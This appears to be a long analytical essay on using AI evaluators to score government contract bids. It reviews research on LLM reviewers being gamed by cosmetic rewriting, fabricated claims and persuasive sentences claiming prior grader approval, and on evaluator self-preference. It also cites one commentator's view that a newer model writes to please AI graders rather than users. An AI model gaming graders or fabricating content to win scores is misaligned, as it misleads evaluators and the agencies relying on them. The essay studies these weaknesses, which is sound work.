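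Qwen's scores were also inconsistent. When it reviewed the same paper three times with the same instructions, the scores differed for 79% of papers, usually by half a point. That much noise can easily hide an effect of a few percentage points. Qwen's scores also agreed poorly with human scores. Across the six models the researchers tested, the best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, while guessing 2.5 for every paper would have missed by 0.68.

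The reason the default edits did worse than the cosmetic ones is less clear, since the model could choose from the same list of edits under both sets of instructions. Under the default instructions, it mainly clarified existing statements. Under the cosmetic instructions, it also often restructured the paper, moving and rewriting passages without changing their meaning. Restructuring may have raised the scores, though nobody tested it separately. It may also be the edit human readers would appreciate most.

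### Why fabrication helped so little

Permission to fabricate helped less than cosmetic editing, although it should have been a large advantage. The table shows that as many papers scored higher with fabrication allowed as with cosmetic editing, but more scored lower.

Hatzel and colleagues suggest two reasons. New claims may have contradicted the rest of the paper, which may have lowered its score in the next review. Safety training may also have limited the model's edits, since the model rarely changed a result or invented evidence outright, although the instructions allowed both.

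The second explanation can't be complete, because the model was already fabricating. It almost always described extra experiments or comparisons, whether or not anyone had carried them out. This may have weakened the papers, since a reader who sees an experiment mentioned without its result will wonder what the result was.

This is only mildly reassuring for agencies. A scientific paper's tables, methods and conclusions have to fit together, so a false statement in one place can contradict something elsewhere. But much of a bid consists of plans. A firm can add a promise of weekly quality reviews without contradicting the rest of its bid, and the evaluator can't check the promise until the work begins. Inventing past contracts or staff would be riskier for the firm, because an agency can look those up.

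### When every applicant uses an LLM

If every bidder uses an LLM, the choice of LLM may start to matter. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) studied this with cover letters. The researchers matched each of ten real job advertisements with 50 real CVs. Eleven models each wrote a letter for every candidate, and nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The researchers could therefore compare the scores of letters written by different models for the same candidate.

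The evaluators broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letter, they gave the highest scores to letters from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 0.45 points above the mean. Letters from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that runs free on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below it.

Most of this advantage vanished when the evaluators could also see the CV. The largest average preference shrank to 0.12 points, and the ranking changed, with GPT-4o-mini falling from a close second on letters alone to slightly below average. The evaluators still agreed strongly about which candidates were best, so the CV seems to have given them most of the information they needed. In a bid, past performance records and the qualifications of named staff are rough equivalents of a CV. An AI evaluator that sees them may pay less attention to the prose, but a summary of the technical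 essay alone would lack that protection.

Pagan and colleagues also worked out how often the choice of model used to write letters could change who made a shortlist. They ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV alone and treated the top 25 as the strong ones. Then they added letters from one model for the strong candidates and from another for the weaker ones. In the worst pairing, the strong candidates had letters from Llama and the weaker ones had letters from DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates lost their places because of this mismatch, in addition to about two who would have lost theirs even if everyone had used the same model, because adding letters changes the scores.

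Among real applicants, the strong ones don't all use the worst tool. A firm bidding for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars is also unlikely to rely on a free model that runs on a laptop. The commercial models were much closer in performance. In head-to-head comparisons with the CV visible, the strongest won 56% of the time on average and the weakest 47%. The choice of model would therefore matter little for most bidders, except in a close contest. Small firms that can't afford good tools, or can't send sensitive bid material to an outside service, could be at a disadvantage.

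The letters' style explained most of the preferences. All nine evaluators rewarded resemblance to the job advertisement, nearly three times as strongly as readability, the next strongest feature. Some of this may be deserved, because a well-suited candidate has more to say that matches the advertisement. But GPT-4o-mini, which wrote for the same candidates as the other models, wrote the letters that most resembled the advertisement and did very well when judged on letters alone. It is therefore reasonable for bidders to copy the solicitation's vocabulary, at least when the evaluator has little else to judge.

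### A preference for its own prose

An evaluator shows self-preference when it scores text from its own model higher than other text of equal merit. Pagan and colleagues found that self-preference varied a lot between models. With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own letters by 0.22 points, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no self-preference.

An earlier study by Xu and colleagues, which Pagan and colleagues summarise, found much larger effects in résumés. LLMs preferred résumés they had written to human-written equivalents 67% to 82% of the time. Candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. These figures probably combine self-preference with a general preference for AI prose, because the comparison was with résumés written by people. When Xu and colleagues compared each model's résumés with another model's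 instead, the results were mixed and some evaluators had no consistent preference.

Bidders may therefore gain a lot from using any capable LLM, and a smaller additional amount from using the same one as the agency. Matching the agency's model would be easiest if agencies published its name or if most of them bought the same one.

According to Pagan and colleagues, Saraf and colleagues found that labelling a text with a model's name could shift an evaluator's preferences by up to 50%, whichever model had written it. Claude favoured text labelled as its own, and Gemini favoured text falsely labelled as Claude's. To increase transparency, the Department of Commerce requires vendors to disclose AI tools, but this disclosure could influence the score if an AI evaluator reads it. An agency can avoid this by keeping the disclosure in a separate file.

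### How far this carries over to bids

None of these experiments used a bid, and US evaluators often use ratings much coarser than a ten-point scale. A gain of 0.45 points would usually leave a bid's rating unchanged. Occasionally it would move the bid up to the next rating, and a higher rating can outweigh millions of dollars in price, as it did in the Air Force contest.

Australia's planned comparison of human and AI scores could also miss small gains, because an AI score raised half a point by a rewrite would probably still count as close to the human score.

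Detailed criteria in a solicitation could make rewriting either less or more effective at raising a score. A precise criterion gives an AI evaluator something firmer to judge than "is this good research?", but it also gives the rewriting model an exact target. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o had both the criteria and the correct analysis and still missed the legal errors, so detailed criteria may not be enough to make an evaluator reliable. Even simple checks can be vulnerable. Baumann and colleagues mention a 2024 trial at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, in which an LLM that checked papers against a list of requirements was helpful but could be gamed.

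Most of the models in these studies are now old. The oldest evidence comes from *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which added persuasive sentences to wrong answers in mathematics, such as a claim that the grader had approved similar reasoning before. All 14 models tested were vulnerable to some extent, and scores rose by up to 8% on average. Larger models were not much more resistant. An agency buying an AI evaluator today would have far better models to choose from, and some of these weaknesses may have shrunk.

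Current models still have limits. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. This result concerns work in general rather than scoring bids. Bidders have newer models too. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not it was what the user wanted. That is one person's impression, but it describes the skill a bidder would want. If writing models improve at pleasing graders as fast as graders improve at judging, the score gains from rewriting might stay about the same.

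The most important missing evidence is whether human readers also prefer the rewritten documents. If they do, even after reading closely, much of what looks like gaming would be ordinary good editing. Hatzel and colleagues say the best test would have human reviewers judge the edited papers as well, but they did not run one. The Polish committee's experience suggests the answer could depend on how much time readers have. Its members saw through the polished judgments after studying three of them against a known legal problem. An official with a dozen 35-page technical essays to get through may never read any of them that carefully.

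## Do readers learn less once polished text is cheap?

Bids could become less informative for two separate reasons. First, LLMs make good text easy to write, so a well-tailored bid no longer shows that the bidder put effort into it or already knew the work. This would happen even if every evaluator were human. Second, bidders may change what they say to suit the software that reads their bids, which they could do without using an LLM.

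An agency that keeps AI out of its evaluations avoids the problems of machine reading, but bidders can still produce polished text with little effort. Most of the evidence from real markets is about how human readers deal with such text. This evidence helps show how much agencies stand to lose whether or not they use AI evaluators, but it can't show how much an AI evaluator would add to the loss.

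### A proposal at one click

The best evidence on easily produced writing comes from Freelancer.com, where people and firms hire freelancers for small jobs such as building a web page. It resembles procurement more than most job markets do. An employer describes the work, and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The website ranks the replies mainly by each freelancer's past reviews, and the employer picks one or hires nobody.

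On 19 April 2023, without warning, the website launched a tool that wrote a proposal from the job description and the freelancer's profile in one click. Only freelancers on the more expensive plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million proposals for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, sent between January and September 2023.

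They measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job by counting the distinctive words it shared with the job description. The measure is crude, since a proposal that merely repeats the description would score well. But before the tool arrived, it helped predict who got the work. Among proposals for the same job, one that scored a standard deviation higher (a usual measure of how widely scores spread) was 17% more likely to win.

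Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect on the writing using difference-in-differences. They subtracted the change in tailoring among freelancers without access from the change among those with access, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so they also had to assume that any difference in its effect on the two groups had stabilized by the time the tool appeared. On that assumption, access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Most proposals from freelancers with access didn't use the tool, so the effect of using it was much larger, at 1.31 standard deviations, which more than doubled the usual tailoring score.

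Freelancers who had previously sent generic proposals gained the most. Those whose earlier proposals were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half as much as the average freelancer. The tool therefore narrowed the gap between careful and careless applicants, which employers had been using to choose between them.

It is less clear whether the tool helped anyone get work. Access seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 5%. That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Cui and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

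### Employers stopped trusting tailored letters

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. These figures compare the whole market before and after the launch, not freelancers with and without the tool, so other changes in the spring of 2023 could have contributed, notably the release of GPT-4. That matters little for the general question, because GPT-4 also made polished text easy to produce, but the entire fall shouldn't be attributed to the tool.

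The link weakened by 70% for proposals that used the tool and by 36% even for those that didn't. Some freelancers in the unassisted group were probably using ChatGPT instead, but others must have tailored their proposals themselves and received less credit for it than they would have a few months earlier. Employers who had hired on the website before the launch cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, compared with a little over a quarter for employers who hadn't.

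Employers had never learned much from tailoring. It accounted for less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks before the launch and about 0.01% afterwards. The average job attracted 51 proposals, most of which were going to fail however well they matched the description. By this measure, employers lost more than half of the little information that tailoring had given them.

Employers made up for some of the loss by relying more on freelancers' reputation scores, whose link to callbacks grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to a hire, the share that freelancers completed, or the prices they charged. These results are reassuring, but they cover only the first five months in a market where past reviews are unusually easy to see. Freelancers with no reviews probably did worse, since employers were giving more weight to reputation.

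Editing times suggest that the text still had some value. Freelancers sent more than three quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute of clicking the button. But when the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average was 0.44%. Freelancers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them, in which case editing wasn't the cause. Even then, employers may have noticed something in the edited text that a count of shared words doesn't measure.

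### Were employers right to stop?

Employers who pay less attention to tailoring may be mistaken, so showing that proposals became less informative also requires knowing how the work turned out. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on the same website in *Making Talk Cheap*, using 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 and the 2.7 million proposals freelancers sent for them between January 2021 and July 2024.

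The researchers had Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, mark a large sample of the proposals on nine criteria instead of counting shared words. Five criteria were about customisation, such as whether the writer had read the details of the job, understood its purpose and avoided stock phrases. Four more general criteria covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Customisation counted double, and a proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no marks for it. On a small sample, the model's marks were at least as close to a person's as two people's marks were to each other. The model marked the proposals years after they were written, so the freelancers had no reason to game it.

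Before ChatGPT, when the average bid was about $149, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Customisation seems to explain all of this effect. Employers paid no detectable premium for the general criteria, including clear English and a professional tone. So these buyers were already ignoring polish and valued evidence that the freelancer had engaged with the job.

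Freelancers took about a minute and a half, on average, to read a job description and send a proposal. When the same person took longer, the proposal usually scored higher, and freelancers hired with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The proposals worked as a costly signal, much like schooling in Spence's example, although they took only a minute or two.

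By the spring and summer of 2024, this pattern had largely disappeared, and the score no longer predicted whether a freelancer would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the website's own tool, those that took longer to write scored lower, perhaps because people who edited the draft replaced some of its tailoring with their own words.

Galdin and Silbert write in their summary that employers were willing to pay for customised proposals before LLMs "but not after". Their estimates show a smaller drop. Each extra point on their 18-point scale was worth about as much as a $9 price cut before LLMs, and about as much as a $3 cut after.

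The result on completed jobs is the most direct evidence that text became less informative because it was easier to produce, and that buyers hadn't merely lost interest in it. But it covers only the freelancers whom employers chose, and employers were choosing differently by then. For example, if employers had started hiring freelancers with weak proposals only if their reviews were excellent, the proposals of those hired would predict less than the proposals of all applicants.

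The average job also attracted more proposals, rising from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Going by their clicks, employers seriously considered about 12 of them before and 17 afterwards, so they passed over a larger share unread. Buyers can therefore end up worse informed when proposals are easier to write, even if the proposals don't become more alike.

### A simulated market with no letters

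Galdin and Silbert's most striking figures come from a simulation, not from hiring observed on Freelancer.com. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market in which more capable freelancers find it easier to write customised proposals, and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. Then they removed the proposals from the model, so that employers see only prices and facts such as a freelancer's reviews and country. The table compares this simulation with what happened on the real website, where many other things changed at the same time.

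| | Simulated market without proposals | Real market after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Hires from the ablest fifth | Down 19% | No estimate |
| Hires from the least able fifth | Up 14% | No estimate |
| Average price paid | Down 5% | Down 5% |
| Share of jobs that led to a hire | Down 1.5% | Down 3% |
| Share of jobs completed | No estimate | Down 1% |

The match on price is probably a coincidence, because all bids on the real website fell by about 4%, including the losing ones. Other data fit the simulation badly. Without letters, employers should rely more on price, but the cheapest bidder won 16% of the real jobs after ChatGPT, down from 24%. This may be because the number of proposals doubled, which gave the cheapest bidder more rivals.

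Able freelancers lose out in the simulation because they tend to charge more and can no longer show why. Reviews and other visible facts don't make up for this, because they explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. If that is right, the employers who turned to work histories in 2023 recovered very little of the information they had lost. But the model estimates ability from how long freelancers spent on their proposals and what they charged, not from a test of their skills, so the 3% figure depends on the assumption that effort in writing reveals skill.

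The simulation also removes all the information in proposals, whereas real proposals kept roughly a third of their value per point, so the real damage by 2024 was probably smaller than the simulation's 19% and 14%. This is hard to check against completed jobs because LLMs also help people write code. A weaker freelancer might have finished a job in 2024 that they would have failed in 2021.

In the simulation, buyers' overall gain from hiring rises by less than 1%, because lower prices more than make up for weaker freelancers. Freelancers' gains fall by 4%. A buyer can therefore learn less from written proposals without losing money, provided many sellers are competing to do a small job cheaply.

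### Grant proposals that reviewers turned down

Reviewers of research grants don't have that consolation, because they don't choose on price. Funders publish the abstracts of winning proposals but keep the losing ones confidential, so it is difficult to study how LLMs have affected reviewers' choices.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, got round this by obtaining every proposal that two large American research universities had submitted between 2021 and 2025. About 4,100 went to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of science. The researchers used the words in each abstract to estimate how much of it an LLM had written or revised. They calibrated the estimate by having an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. From 2023 onwards, the abstracts fell into two groups, with estimated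 LLM shares close to zero in one and around 10% to 15% in the other.

The researchers then compared proposals by the same person, so that differences in ability between scientists couldn't explain the results. At NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of LLM use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. At NSF they found no significant link, but the sample was less than half the size, so they could easily have missed a modest one.

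The NIH result could mean that LLMs helped proposals get past reviewers who would otherwise have rejected them. It could also mean that scientists use LLMs more on safe, well-developed projects that would have won anyway, or that LLMs helped reviewers by explaining good ideas more clearly. Qian and colleagues describe the link only as a correlation.

In public records of NIH awards, high LLM use was associated with about 5% more publications, but not with more publications that were highly cited. This counts somewhat against the idea that smooth writing fooled reviewers into funding weak projects, since those projects should have produced less. The evidence isn't strong, because the awards were only a year or two old and a scientist who drafts proposals with an LLM probably drafts papers with one too.

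### Closer to last year's winners

The same study found more consistent evidence of homogenisation. Qian and colleagues measured how much each abstract differed in meaning from those the same agency had funded the year before. Abstracts with more LLM use differed less, at both agencies and among both submissions and awards. Among NSF awards, abstracts with high LLM use ranked about 5 places lower for distinctiveness, on a scale from 1 to 100, than those with low use. The difference for NIH awards was about 4 places.

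Rewriting experiments had shown that LLMs make papers sound more alike without changing the research in them. In this study, the ideas may also have been more conventional. When the researchers had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021, the distance to earlier awards hardly changed, so style seems to have little effect on their measure. But the link was no longer statistically significant when they calibrated their estimate of LLM use with Google's Gemini instead of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They think this is because the Gemini model came out after scientists had written many of the proposals.

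Causation could also run the other way. Scientists may use an LLM more for conventional projects, because it was trained on many similar proposals, and write unusual proposals by hand. Either way, reviewers would face proposals that differ less from past winners. That could make the proposals harder to tell apart, but the study doesn't test this. Testing it would require checking whether reviewers' scores predict research results less well than they used to.

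A much larger study can't settle the matter because it includes only funded proposals. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) analysed 221,425 abstracts from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, from late 2017 to mid-2026. It tracked 68 words and phrases that LLMs tend to overuse. After ChatGPT came out, these became 52% more common at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI. Sentences and abstracts stayed about the same length, so the change was in word choice.

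This shows that LLM-influenced writing is common among winners, but not that it helps anyone win. To test that, we would also need to know how many of all applicants used an LLM. Suppose 30% of funded abstracts show signs of one. If 30% of all applicants used an LLM, they won at the same rate as other applicants. If only 15% did, they won more often, and if 60% did, they won less often.

The word count may be becoming less reliable even as a measure of LLM use. In the latest quarters, the words became less common at NSF and UKRI but kept spreading at NIH. The declines may mean that scientists are using LLMs less, that newer models no longer use the telltale words, or that people have learned to delete them. Naser can't tell which. An agency that tried to spot LLM-written bids by counting these words would have the same difficulty.

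### When companies write for algorithms

None of these studies is about machine reading. The best evidence on that is older and comes from finance, where investors were using software to read company reports long before ChatGPT.

American companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used the SEC's download records for these reports. They counted a visitor as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of the total. Quantitative hedge funds were among the heaviest downloaders.

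The researchers used past downloads of each company's files to estimate how many machine downloads it should expect. Companies that expected more of them produced files that were easier for software to process, for example with properly labelled tables. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads went with an increase of up to 0.24 standard deviations in this kind of readability. Downloads by people made no difference. Investors would have little reason to object to files that are easier for software to process.

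Changes in tone are more worrying, and Cao and colleagues used the publication of a new word list to test for them. Software often judged the tone of a report by counting negative words. The older list came from a general psychological dictionary and counted terms like "liability" as negative, though they are routine in finance. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial documents, and it became a standard tool for algorithms. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding the words on the new list only after 2011.

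In a sample of about 325,000 filings, companies with many machine readers and those with few showed similar trends in their use of negative words until 2011. After that, each additional standard deviation of machine readership was associated with about one fewer negative word per thousand, from an average of 16. Words on the older list of negative words didn't decline in the same way and may even have become slightly more common, which suggests that some companies were swapping one negative word for another.

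Across all companies, the words that declined most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "termination". Investors would want to know about a restatement, which is a correction to published accounts. The result held when the researchers allowed for actual restatements, restructurings and sackings of chief executives, which suggests that companies weren't simply having less bad news as they recovered from the financial crisis.

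Companies that were about to raise money cut the negative words more, and those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less. Companies seem to soften their language more when they have something to gain and less when they could be sued for it.

Cao and colleagues also tested the idea on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that takes account of whole sentences. After its release, companies whose investors had AI expertise reduced the share of sentences that a version of BERT would class as negative, so better software didn't end the adaptation. The companies' managers also sounded more positive on calls with investors, at least according to software that rates voices. No independent team seems to have replicated the main result since Cao and colleagues published it in *The Review of Financial Studies* in 2023.

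The evidence that investors ended up worse informed is much weaker. In a footnote, the researchers report that the negative words predicted share prices less well after 2011. Companies may have made the words less informative, or traders may have started using the published method, which usually removes the opportunity to profit from it. The study shows fairly convincingly that writers adapt to a machine reader, but not how much information readers lose as a result.

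### What should carry over to contract bids

The Freelancer.com finding most likely to apply to bids is that tailoring loses its value as evidence once anyone can produce it. This applies most to the firm's account of its "understanding" and "approach". The loss could be larger than on Freelancer.com, because a 35-page technical essay used to take weeks, while a freelancer's proposal took a minute or two. But an LLM can't infer from the solicitation which engineers a firm has available or what went wrong on its last contract. Such details should stay informative for longer, provided the firm can't safely invent them.

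Agencies will probably adjust more slowly than employers did on Freelancer.com. Those employers were free to discount tailored letters and began doing so within a month. A US agency has to evaluate bids on the factors it announced in advance, and a losing bidder can protest if it doesn't. An evaluator who no longer trusts polished essays may still have to rate them highly because they meet the published criteria. For a while, agencies could learn less from technical essays but still give them as much weight in the award. That would be more harmful than the loss of information alone, which is all that happened on Freelancer.com.

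Agencies also have bidders' track records, the other kind of evidence that employers turned to. Officials should learn more from a record of similar contracts, with references they can call, than employers did from star ratings on small jobs. Agencies could give that record more weight in later solicitations, but newer firms would then find it harder to win work, as freelancers without reviews probably did.

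Price protects buyers less than the simulation suggests. Simulated employers neither gained nor lost because dozens of freelancers competed for each small job and weaker hires cost less. The Air Force had only twelve bids for its intelligence analysts and paid extra for a better-rated one. If ratings come to reflect essays that anyone could generate, an agency in that position could pay the premium and get nothing for it. It could also lose far more than the contract price if the winner fails, which is rarely true of a $100 coding job.

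The 4-point advantage at NIH is weak evidence about contracts, where price and past performance also affect who wins. Bids also may not drift towards last year's winners the way grant proposals do. Funders publish the abstracts of successful grants, so both scientists and LLMs can learn from them, but agencies seldom publish winning bids. Bidders who use LLMs would more likely converge on the wording of the solicitation, which every bidder has.

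The results on company filings are the best guide to what bidders will do when they expect an AI evaluator, though financial reports are very different from bids. They suggest that firms will learn which words the software scores poorly, and that a better model will only change what they learn. Companies facing lawsuits were slower to drop negative words, so bidders will probably be cautious about anything that becomes a term of the contract, such as a staffing level or a delivery date. They have much more freedom in descriptions that don't bind them.

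## When would competition turn this into a race to the bottom?

Firms will write for an AI evaluator when they expect it to be profitable. This becomes a race to the bottom only if the buyer also ends up worse informed, and some races only waste the bidders' money. Nobody seems to have measured which of these happens in procurement, so the argument rests on economic models whose assumptions fit some contests much better than others.

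### The bidders' dilemma

In an invented example, two equally good firms compete for a contract that would earn the winner a profit of 100. If neither writes its bid for the AI evaluator, each has a 50% chance of winning. Writing for the evaluator costs 5 and raises a firm's chance to 70% if its rival doesn't do the same. If both do it, the effects cancel out and each has a 50% chance again. The table shows what one firm earns on average, after costs.

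| | Rival abstains | Rival writes for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Firm abstains | 50 | 30 |
| Firm writes for the machine | 65 | 45 |

The firm is better off by 15 if it writes for the machine, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both write for the machine and earn 45 each, though they would have earned 50 each if both had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The firms can't easily agree to abstain, because neither could check that the other was complying, and competitors who coordinate their bids may be suspected of collusion.

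The buyer is no worse informed in this example. The firms are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one wins, and the only loss is the 10 they spend between them. The buyer may later bear some of that cost through higher prices, since firms have to recover what they spend on bidding.

Writing a bid for the AI evaluator pays if the profit from winning, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, is more than the cost. With a profit of 100 and a cost of 5, a firm breaks even if its chance rises by 5 percentage points. The real effect may well be smaller than the 20 points in the example, because rewriting experiments found only small and unreliable gains in scores. But rewriting is very cheap. If a firm stands to make $1 million and spends $1,000 on rewriting a bid and checking the result, it breaks even if its chance of winning rises by a tenth of a percentage point.

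Bidders often don't know whether software will score their bids. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends models of this kind to people who don't fully understand the rule that judges them, perhaps because it is complex or proprietary. In the invented example, a firm that sees a one-in-four chance of machine scoring expects to gain 5 percentage points by rewriting its bid, and breaks even. If the cost of rewriting fell from 5 to 1, the firm would break even at a one-in-twenty chance. This assumes that a human reader wouldn't mind the rewritten text.

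Having more rivals can weaken the incentive, though not by much. Suppose twelve equal firms bid, as they did for the Air Force's intelligence contract, and the award works like a lottery. A firm gets three tickets if it abstains and seven if it writes for the machine, so with only two firms, one that writes for the machine still has a 70% chance against one that abstains. At a cost of 5, ten of the twelve firms write for the machine. The other two abstain because switching would raise each one's chance of winning by slightly less than 5 points. At a cost of 1, all twelve write for the machine.

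Cheap LLMs could therefore draw every firm into the race. That might even be better for the buyer, because when only some firms take part, the two that abstain are less likely to win, for a reason unrelated to merit.

### When scores stop tracking quality

Suppose a bid's score is its quality plus whatever it gains from gaming. In another invented example, three bids have qualities of 60, 65 and 70. If every bid gains 10 points, the best bid still wins. If the weakest bid gains 15 and the others gain 3, the scores are 75, 68 and 73, and the weakest bid wins.

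Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) analyses the case where everyone is equally able to distort what the buyer sees. Everyone then distorts it by the same amount, so a buyer who expects this can subtract it. Rating scales with a top grade are an exception. If an extra 10 points moves every bid up to "outstanding", the ratings no longer separate the bidders, and the agency has to choose by price or by the reasons behind the ratings.

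When the gains differ, the damage depends on how widely they vary. If they vary independently of quality, the correlation between score and quality is the standard deviation of quality divided by the standard deviation of the score. The score's variance is the sum of the variances of quality and gains, so if the standard deviation of gains is half that of quality, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or 0.89. The invented figures below show the effect on the buyer, assuming quality and gains both follow a bell curve. The last column gives the winner's average quality in standard deviations above the average bidder.

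| Variation in gaming gains, relative to quality | Correlation of score with quality | Chance that the better of two bids scores higher | Average quality of the winner among 12 bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 1.63 |
| Half | 0.89 | 85% | 1.46 |
| Equal | 0.71 | 75% | 1.15 |
| Double | 0.45 | 65% | 0.73 |

Choosing at random would give 50% in the third column and zero in the last. A modest amount of uneven gaming does limited harm, but the harm grows quickly.

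The table overstates the damage in one respect, because it assumes that evaluators make no errors before gaming begins. If their errors already vary as much as quality does, the correlation starts at 0.71, and gaming gains that vary half as much as quality lower it only to 0.67.

### Why higher stakes make it worse

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains why a buyer can't simply correct for gaming when some bidders do it more than others. In its model, people differ in two hidden traits. Their "natural action" is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their gaming ability is how easily they can go beyond it.

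In Spence's schooling example, workers differed only in a hidden ability, which an employer could infer from their schooling even though all of them wanted to impress. When firms differ in both quality and skill at gaming the score, a high score can reflect either one. Frankel and Kartik show that as the incentive to score highly increases, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would have done without that incentive.

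A follow-up by Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, puts this in a simple formula:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is what the buyer sees, η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, and β is the weight the buyer's decision gives to x. The parameter m measures how strongly people in general respond to that weight, and it may be higher, for example, when the data are easy to manipulate. Doubling m doubles the variation in gaming gains, so the next row down in the table applies. If LLMs made text twice as easy to manipulate, the correlation could therefore fall from 0.89 to 0.71 without any firm becoming less honest.

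A buyer who notices that firms are gaming the text can give it less weight, which also gives firms less reason to game it. Suppose that if the buyer took scores at face value, with a weight of 1, the gains from gaming would vary across firms as much as quality does. The correlation between scores and quality would then be 0.71. If the buyer instead keeps re-estimating how much weight the scores deserve, the weight will settle at about 0.68 and the correlation will rise to 0.83. US agencies can't change the weight partway through a competition, but they can change it from one solicitation to the next.

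In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik also find that letting more people see someone's actions can leave the existing observers worse informed, because it raises the stakes for that person. Something similar could happen if many agencies bought the same AI evaluator. A firm that learned what the software rewards could use that knowledge in every bid. Each agency that adopted the software would therefore give firms more reason to game it, and the other agencies using it would learn less from the bids they receive.

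### Moving the pass mark

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can pay to change how they appear. In one of its examples, a school selects pupils by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school, so parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

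A firm (the Contestant) changes its bid only if acceptance is worth more than the change costs, and the agency (the Jury) can plan for this. Suppose the agency wants to accept every firm whose honest score is at least 60, and every firm finds it worthwhile to add up to 10 points by gaming the evaluation. If the pass mark is 60, firms with honest scores as low as 50 get through. If the agency raises it to 70, it accepts exactly the firms it wanted, but those with honest scores between 60 and 70 now have to waste effort on gaming the evaluation to pass.

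This no longer works if some firms can add 20 points and others can't add any. With a pass mark of 70, a firm with an honest score of 50 passes if it can add the points, while a firm with an honest score of 65 fails if it can't. No other pass mark sorts both groups correctly.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design a nearly optimal classification rule when the costs of gaming have a fairly simple structure, but they proved that for costs in general, even coming close to the best rule is computationally intractable. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had only a rough estimate of its cost. Gaming is unusually hard for spammers, however, because removing the harmful link from a message defeats its purpose, whereas a bidder can usually remove a caveat and still send the bid.

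Evaluators could keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Secrecy also gives insiders who know how the system works an advantage. It could therefore lower the average gain from gaming but make gains more uneven, and it is the unevenness that damages the ranking.

### Who gains most from gaming?

The calculations in the table assume that how much a firm gains from gaming is unrelated to its quality. If better firms gain more, competition could make scores more informative. This seems to have happened in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. *Stakes and Signals* found a wider gap between rich and poor students on the high-stakes exam, probably because wealthier families paid for preparation.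 Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university.

Studying for an entrance exam may teach students something they can use at university, and wealth may help them there as well. A firm with a good bid department might also be better managed in general, but that connection is less direct because the bid writers may never work on the contract.

Gaming could also help weak bidders most, as cosmetic editing seemed to do for rejected scientific papers. Suppose it halves every gap in quality between firms. The order doesn't change, so a perfect evaluator would still pick the best firm. But if evaluators make errors that vary as much as quality originally did, the correlation between their scores and quality falls from 0.71 to 0.45, because the same errors are now larger relative to the gaps.

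### When effort moves from planning to presentation

So far, gaming has changed a bid's score but not what the firm offers. Firms also have limited time before a deadline, and a scoring rule influences how they spend it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study this using the example of a student who can learn the material, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Learning raises both the test and homework scores, while each form of cheating raises only one.

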